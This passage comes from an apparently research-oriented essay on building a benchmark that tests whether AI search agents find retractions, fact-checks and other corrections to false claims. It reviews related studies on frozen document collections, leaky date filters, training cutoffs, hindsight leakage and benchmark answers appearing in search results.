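With a frozen collection, testers can have every version search the same pages, repeat the experiment, and plant a rebuttal without putting a false page on the internet. But the collection has to be large enough to make searching difficult. Pavlíček and colleagues used small collections with only 46 and 52 passages for their two Wikipedia datasets. Across all three datasets, one search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, so a second search had almost nothing left to find. With the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, single-search accuracy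 fell by 17 to 29 points.

The collection must also contain the corrections. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 145 retracted papers in a large collection of scientific articles. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Testers who used such a collection unchanged would wrongly assume it contained corrections to many claims, and might then blame the queries for not finding them.

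El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that search engines' date filters are unreliable, which makes them a poor way to recreate the web before a correction. They searched for evidence on about 390 forecasting questions, asking only for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened. For 41% of the questions on Google, a page directly gave away the answer.

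Some publishers had updated an old page without changing its date. In other cases the article was old, but a list of related stories beside it contained recent news. The list beside one 2016 article mentioned a missile launch from December 2023. A vinegar article from 2024 could similarly carry a link to news of the retraction, so testers need copies saved before September 2025.

But a frozen collection can't show how a commercial search engine would rank the corrections, so a smaller test on the live web could check whether the main result holds there. All four versions should run at about the same time, because an article published between runs could help one version and not another.

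### What the model already knows

A model may also know about a correction from its training. The best claims to test are therefore ones that publishers corrected after the model's training data ended, so the model can find the correction only by searching. These claims stop being useful once a new model has trained on the corrections, so the benchmark needs regular replacements.

In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) describe a way to produce test cases. Their program takes recent deaths and departures from office from Wikidata, a public database, and writes two questions about each. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, the direct question asked whether he was alive. The indirect question asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, without mentioning him. They kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned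 off, recommended the person every time.

At high reasoning effort, agents nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly, but their accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower on the indirect ones. In 13 of 15 setups that recorded the searches, more than three quarters of the failures on deaths occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive. Retractions may cause similar failures, because a user who asks about vinegar doesn't normally ask whether a trial has been retracted.

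### Answers that leak into the test

Fact-checking benchmarks often contain information that became available only after the claim. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured fact-checking accuracy on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims, first with the usual evidence and then with only the pages they could date to before each claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with the usual evidence and 78.2% with the restricted set, a difference of 6.3 points before rounding. They attribute 3.1 points of this difference to hindsight. The rest reflects the restricted set having less evidence.

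One remedy is to remove the fact-checks. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) filters out more than 150 fact-checking domains and uses a date filter. That makes sense for testing whether a system can check a new claim by itself. In a test of disconfirming searches, however, published fact-checks are part of what the agent should find, and removing them makes a corrected false claim look uncorrected. Testers could run the same claims with and without the fact-checks to measure how much the agent depends on them.

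The benchmark's own answers are different, because no ordinary user would have them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that agents sometimes come across test questions and answers online. This was possible for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical exam dataset. The paper estimates that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, more than the one-point gain in the sample-size example. Leaks could also favour one version of the search over another, since different queries find different pages. The testers should therefore keep the answers private and inspect the pages each version opens.

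### What existing benchmarks offer

Several benchmarks already contain conflicting evidence, but many give the model the documents instead of making it search. *DRNOISE* is an exception, with planted documents and agents that have to search. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) grades whether a response suits the type of conflict. This could help detect false balance, because a good answer to a real scientific disagreement differs from a good answer to misinformation. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) likewise separates outdated information from misinformation, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) mixes misinformation with ambiguous questions and irrelevant pages. *SealQA* (2025) uses expert-selected, naturally occurring questions that involve problems such as misinformation and facts that have changed.

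Retracted papers have received less attention. Hammer's test compared tools, not different kinds of search. The researchers later added sound articles as a control, but they asked only for overviews and lists of articles on those topics. They never asked whether the sound articles had been retracted, so the test can't measure how often the tools would wrongly say yes. Single examples are even less reliable. In a second trial by Tay, the research tool Undermind flagged a retraction after missing one in the first trial, apparently because its records now had "RETRACTED" in the title.

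None of these benchmarks compares searches for rebuttals with an equal number of neutral searches on both true and false claims. A developer could build much of such a test by collecting recent retractions with *BlindToChange*'s method and planting false rebuttals with *DRNOISE*'s. Errata to Internet standards and official corrections to EU law could supply claims from outside science.

Uncorrected false claims would be the hardest to label, because there is no published correction to rely on. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge, working unaided, judged only 60.8% of a set of checkable claims correctly. *DeepFact* therefore lets the benchmark's labels change as new evidence comes in. The same rule would be useful here, because an agent that found an error the experts had missed would otherwise lose points.
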